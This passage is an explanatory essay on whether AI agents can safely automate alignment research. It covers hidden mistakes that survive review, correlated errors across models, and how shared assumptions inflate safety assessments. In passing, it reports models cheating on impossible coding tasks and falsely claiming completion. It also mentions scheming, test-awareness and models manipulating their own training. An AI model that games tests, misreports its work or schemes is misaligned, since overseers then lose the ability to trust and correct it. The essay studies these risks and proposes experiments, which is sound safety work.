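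| Kanke | Which of its own five experiments is most worthwhile | AI auditors' ranking after the experiments | 38%, with 20% expected by chance |
| The four safety papers | Which experiments should follow a finding | What the paper's researchers did | From 2 of 7 to 8 of 8 for all models together |
| Ho and colleagues | Whether a plan can test its hypothesis | Reviewers' scores for soundness | 74% of unsound plans approved |

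TASTE comes closest in subject matter. One of its proposals is to test whether an attacker that can observe a control system in operation, for example through its response times, does better than one that has only read the specification. Anyone scoring that proposal would probably consider whether such an attacker is realistic. But the benchmark records only which of two whole proposals a researcher preferred, so a model could agree with the researcher for an unrelated reason, such as clearer writing.

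The TasteVal tasks with a hidden score come closest in form to scalable oversight and control experiments, because the models had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data was. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting measure often predicted the real score poorly. Building such a measure is a small version of choosing a proxy, and Opus 5.0, the stronger model, seems to have been better at it. Jaffe and Sherburn needed the real score to see how well the models' measures worked.

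AI companies did not appear to be delegating the larger research choices to AI agents in early 2026. Kanke notes that METR assessed the use of agents inside four leading companies and found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

Researchers could test a model's judgment directly by showing it the original plan for a study whose flaws came to light later, asking what might make the result misleading, and comparing its answer with what went wrong. Wen and colleagues' math and code datasets would be good cases, because nobody on the team foresaw the shortcuts that agents found in them. So would the early debate training runs without a word limit. A model that predicted such problems more often than experienced researchers did would show a useful kind of judgment, provided it hadn't read about them in training.

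Such a test would cover only flaws that have already become apparent. A proxy task that misrepresents superhuman supervision might cause no visible problem until someone relies on it, so nobody could include that flaw in the answer key before then.

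## Deciding what a result shows about stronger systems

In one experiment, human judges reached 84% accuracy after debates about stories they hadn't read. A developer wants to know, for example, whether the same protocol would expose a lie by a system more capable than any person. There is no formula for working that out from the accuracy figure, so researchers have to judge how closely the experiment resembles the case they care about. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers could get this judgment badly wrong without noticing, even if none of the AI agents helping them is trying to deceive them.

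### How mistakes could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. Agents and researchers gather evidence about the new system and combine it into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the system is scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the developer will fail to align the new system but believe it has succeeded. They set aside the possibility that agents sabotage the work. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next system, because the developer would then at least know that it had failed.

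The argument starts from the premise that researchers can measure alignment only through proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. This premise is hard to dispute.

The next premise is that people are bad at judging how relevant such a proxy is. Bowkis and colleagues support it with cases like the belief in the ether. These cases show that whole fields can misjudge evidence, but not how often that would happen here. Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The two views are partly compatible, because a reviewer may be able to tell that an honesty test was well designed and still misjudge what it implies about a more capable model.

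Developers train agents partly on people's ratings, and people also review the agents' research. If raters and reviewers share such blind spots, they will overlook the same kinds of mistakes, which will then get through both training and review. Agents already make many mistakes that people do catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples.

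### Why automation could make mistakes harder to find

Human research contains hidden mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect them to be a bigger problem in automated research. One is that training optimizes an agent's work for human approval. Suppose a batch of research contains 100 mistakes, half obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 50 and miss 50. If training then eliminates mistakes in those same proportions, the next batch will contain 5 obvious mistakes and 45 subtle ones, and reviewers will catch 9 and miss 41. The number they catch has fallen by 82% but the number they miss by only 18%, so the research seems to have improved much more than it has.

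Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never think to check. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might recognize a test from clues that are much harder to spot than a file name.

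Agents that run on the same model also share blind spots, and using models from different companies may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if both were relatively accurate. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, despite having no publicly known connection.

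*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. Those figures probably overstate the models' shared bias. If three forecasters all sensibly give an unpredictable event a 50% chance, their errors will be identical whatever the outcome.

The volume of research is another problem, because agents can write more than people have time to read closely, and hurried reviewers miss more. A larger body of research also has more hidden connections between its parts.

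The last reason is that aligning a superhuman system may require arguments that people can't follow at all. That hasn't happened yet in weak-to-strong supervision. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' methods, in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. But they expect agents rewarded only for results to produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest also training agents to make their work legible.

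People might protect themselves by trusting automated research less. If they gave a million AI-written papers only as much weight as a few thousand human ones, they would learn slowly but wouldn't become overconfident. But the right discount is hard to choose. In the invented example, a reviewer who judged the second batch by its visible mistakes would trust it about five times as much as the first, although it contained almost as many hidden mistakes.

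### Whether developers can learn from failure

In most fields, people can correct a wrong judgment later. Physicists abandoned mistaken theories when experiments contradicted them, although Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They think alignment researchers can't rely on correcting mistakes later, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

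Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that developers need a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they have reason to trust, rather than a way to align a superintelligence directly. People will still be able to read and understand that model's work. He expects progress toward such a model to come in many small steps, so safeguards can improve along the way. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes another researcher, Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it. He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly.

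The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for this view. It was a serious failure, but people noticed it, investigated it and could change their safeguards. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about failures that stay hidden until a system is too capable to correct, and a visible, recoverable failure is weak evidence of how common those are.

Small steps between generations don't remove the problem either. If each safety assessment has a 2% chance of a serious undetected mistake, the chance of at least one over ten generations is about 18%, assuming the mistakes are independent. Small steps would help a great deal if each new generation tended to expose the mistakes made about the previous one, but much less if a flawed system helped assess its successor, as planned.

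Griffin identifies the same uncertainty in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* and attributes the disagreement partly to differing views on how continuous progress will be and how much today's experiments teach us about superhuman systems. Leike acknowledges that current methods will work less well once people can't understand what models are doing. He also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite spending much of 2025 on them.

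### Ten results that rest on one assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is right. Suppose a developer starts at even odds that a system is unsafe and then gets ten independent results, each of which halves the odds. The odds fall to

1 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

which is a probability of about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten results rest on a single assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of papers that all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their character. The developer is 90% confident in the assumption, and if it is false, the results say nothing about safety. The probability that the system is unsafe is then

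0.9 × 1/1,025 + 0.1 × 1/2 ≈ 5.1%

or about fifty times as high. The second term accounts for nearly all of it, because whenever the assumption is false, the developer is back at even odds.

| What the ten results rest on | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| No doubtful assumptions | 0.1% |
| Ten separate assumptions, one for each result | 0.25% |
| Two separate assumptions, each behind five results | 1.1% |
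| One assumption behind all ten | 5.1% |

The developer is 90% confident in each assumption in the table, and the assumptions are independent. With one shared assumption, an eleventh result would lower the risk only from 5.09% to 5.04%, and no number of further results could bring it below 5%. Raising confidence in the assumption from 90% to 98% would lower the risk to about 1.1%. Testing the assumption would therefore be much more useful than running more experiments that depend on it.

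These figures hold confidence in the assumption at 90%, which is optimistic if a broken test tends to give reassuring results. Suppose that an unsafe system passes each test half the time when the assumption is true, and that every system passes every test when it is false. Ten passes in a row are then evidence against the assumption, so confidence in it falls to about 82%, and the probability that the system is unsafe is higher, at about 9%.

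The same principle applies to any estimate of a small risk. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examined the safety of particle physics experiments, points out that a risk assessment's probability of disaster assumes that its main argument is correct. People's confidence that dropping a pencil is harmless doesn't depend on one argument, because they have dropped a great many pencils. This experience answers some people's objection that the paper's reasoning could forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that to be harmless. Nobody has comparable experience with superhuman AI systems.

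Treating correlated claims as independent can make an assessment too cautious. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studied a small piece of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, with seven parts that all had to hold. If the parts were independent, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If they were either all true or all false, 95% confidence in each would be enough. Shared doubts weaken a conclusion when several results each support it separately, but can strengthen it when every step has to hold. Someone therefore has to work out how the evidence fits together before deciding whether assuming independence is too optimistic or too cautious.

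Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Others may go unnoticed, and a reviewer who compares papers two at a time can miss a dependency among three. To reduce the number of connections to understand, a developer could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Existing oversight protocols don't solve this. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain estimates that depend on one another.

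### Extending success on scored problems

Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers make progress on problems that have no score. People would act as the weak supervisor, giving a stronger model their imperfect judgments about, for example, how relevant an experiment is. A good enough method would draw out the model's knowledge despite the mistakes in those judgments.

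If such a method existed, it would answer much of the argument, because it would not need reliable human judgment, but it is hard to show that a method is general. Researchers can test it on more datasets, and each success on a truly different one should make them more confident. Those datasets all have known answers, though, so someone still has to judge whether the method would also work on problems without known answers. Even on scored problems, the agents' methods have not always worked on new datasets or on a production model.

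Chen and colleagues respond by limiting what they automate. They consider work on well-measured alignment failures comparatively safe to automate because success is measured on benchmarks chosen in advance, so an agent can't succeed merely by persuading a reviewer. This is a good answer to the concern about flawed human judgment for individual methods. But as they acknowledge, the benchmarks are proxies for how a model behaves in deployment, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

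Their experiment with a production model comes closest to one step of the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticize. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on an index of general capability, improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. This shows that an agent can raise the measured alignment of a slightly more capable model, but it provides little evidence about much larger capability gaps or about behavior that the audit didn't cover.

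Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. If the measured failures made up 40% of the total risk, eliminating all of them would still leave 60%, and benchmarks can't measure the true share. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation from what researchers knew about the previous one, using past generations as examples. Researchers could then score part of the extrapolation from one system to the next. But the model could learn only from failures that people noticed and from generations whose work they could still evaluate.

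### Experiments on research judgment

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments, most of which need a task that is hard to judge but has a known answer. One way to get such a task is to give non-experts something only experts can check, as in sandwiching. Bowkis and colleagues particularly want tasks where the pieces of evidence are correlated in complicated ways.

For instance, experimenters could ask people without medical training to read ten studies of a drug, several based on the same patients, and estimate how likely the drug is to work. Specialists would supply the reference estimate. Some participants would work alone, some would use an existing protocol such as debate, and others would use a new protocol designed to reveal what the studies have in common.

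If the new protocol moved participants' estimates closer to the specialists', that would show that people can use it to combine evidence they couldn't weigh by themselves, which debates about single facts haven't tested. But it wouldn't show that the protocol works when the specialists are wrong, because the estimates are scored against the specialists' opinion. A failure would be easier to interpret. If a protocol can't help laypeople reach conclusions that specialists already know how to reach, developers have little reason to rely on it for questions nobody can answer.

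The other proposals would test different parts of the argument:

| Experiment | How to score it | What a good result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents continue a finished project from its notes, logs and code | Compare their work with that of human researchers | Agents can carry on research about as well as people on known problems | Whether they could tell when a whole field is mistaken |
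| Agents forecast events that depend on one another | Compare the forecasts with what happened | Agents can combine correlated estimates | Whether they would notice an unfamiliar kind of dependency |
| Non-experts and agents work in teams with different structures and review methods | Count how often each team reaches the known result | Some ways of dividing the work catch more mistakes | Whether they would still work with agents far beyond the team |
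| Agents train on various easier tasks and then attempt finished research problems | Compare their answers with the published results | Skill at some of the easier tasks carries over to research | Whether it would carry over for more capable agents |
| An agent replaces a large body of research with a few new papers | See how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them | People could follow the research by reading much less | Whether the original conclusions were right |
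| A red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers | Count how many the blue team catches, and how serious the missed ones are | Reviewers can find errors of the kinds planted | Whether they would find errors that nobody thought to plant |

The forecasting experiment is the most direct test of the mistake in the worked example. If two events each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of both is 1% if they are independent, but 10% if they always occur together. An agent that ignores such connections will be repeatedly wrong over a large set of related events, and the mistake will show up in its score without anyone having to judge its reasoning.

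An agent could do well on this test by learning from the past which events tend to occur together. Before 2008, analysts priced mortgage securities using correlations estimated largely from years when house prices had risen, and those estimates failed when prices fell nationwide. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar danger for AI research. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once, including papers whose errors had never coincided before.
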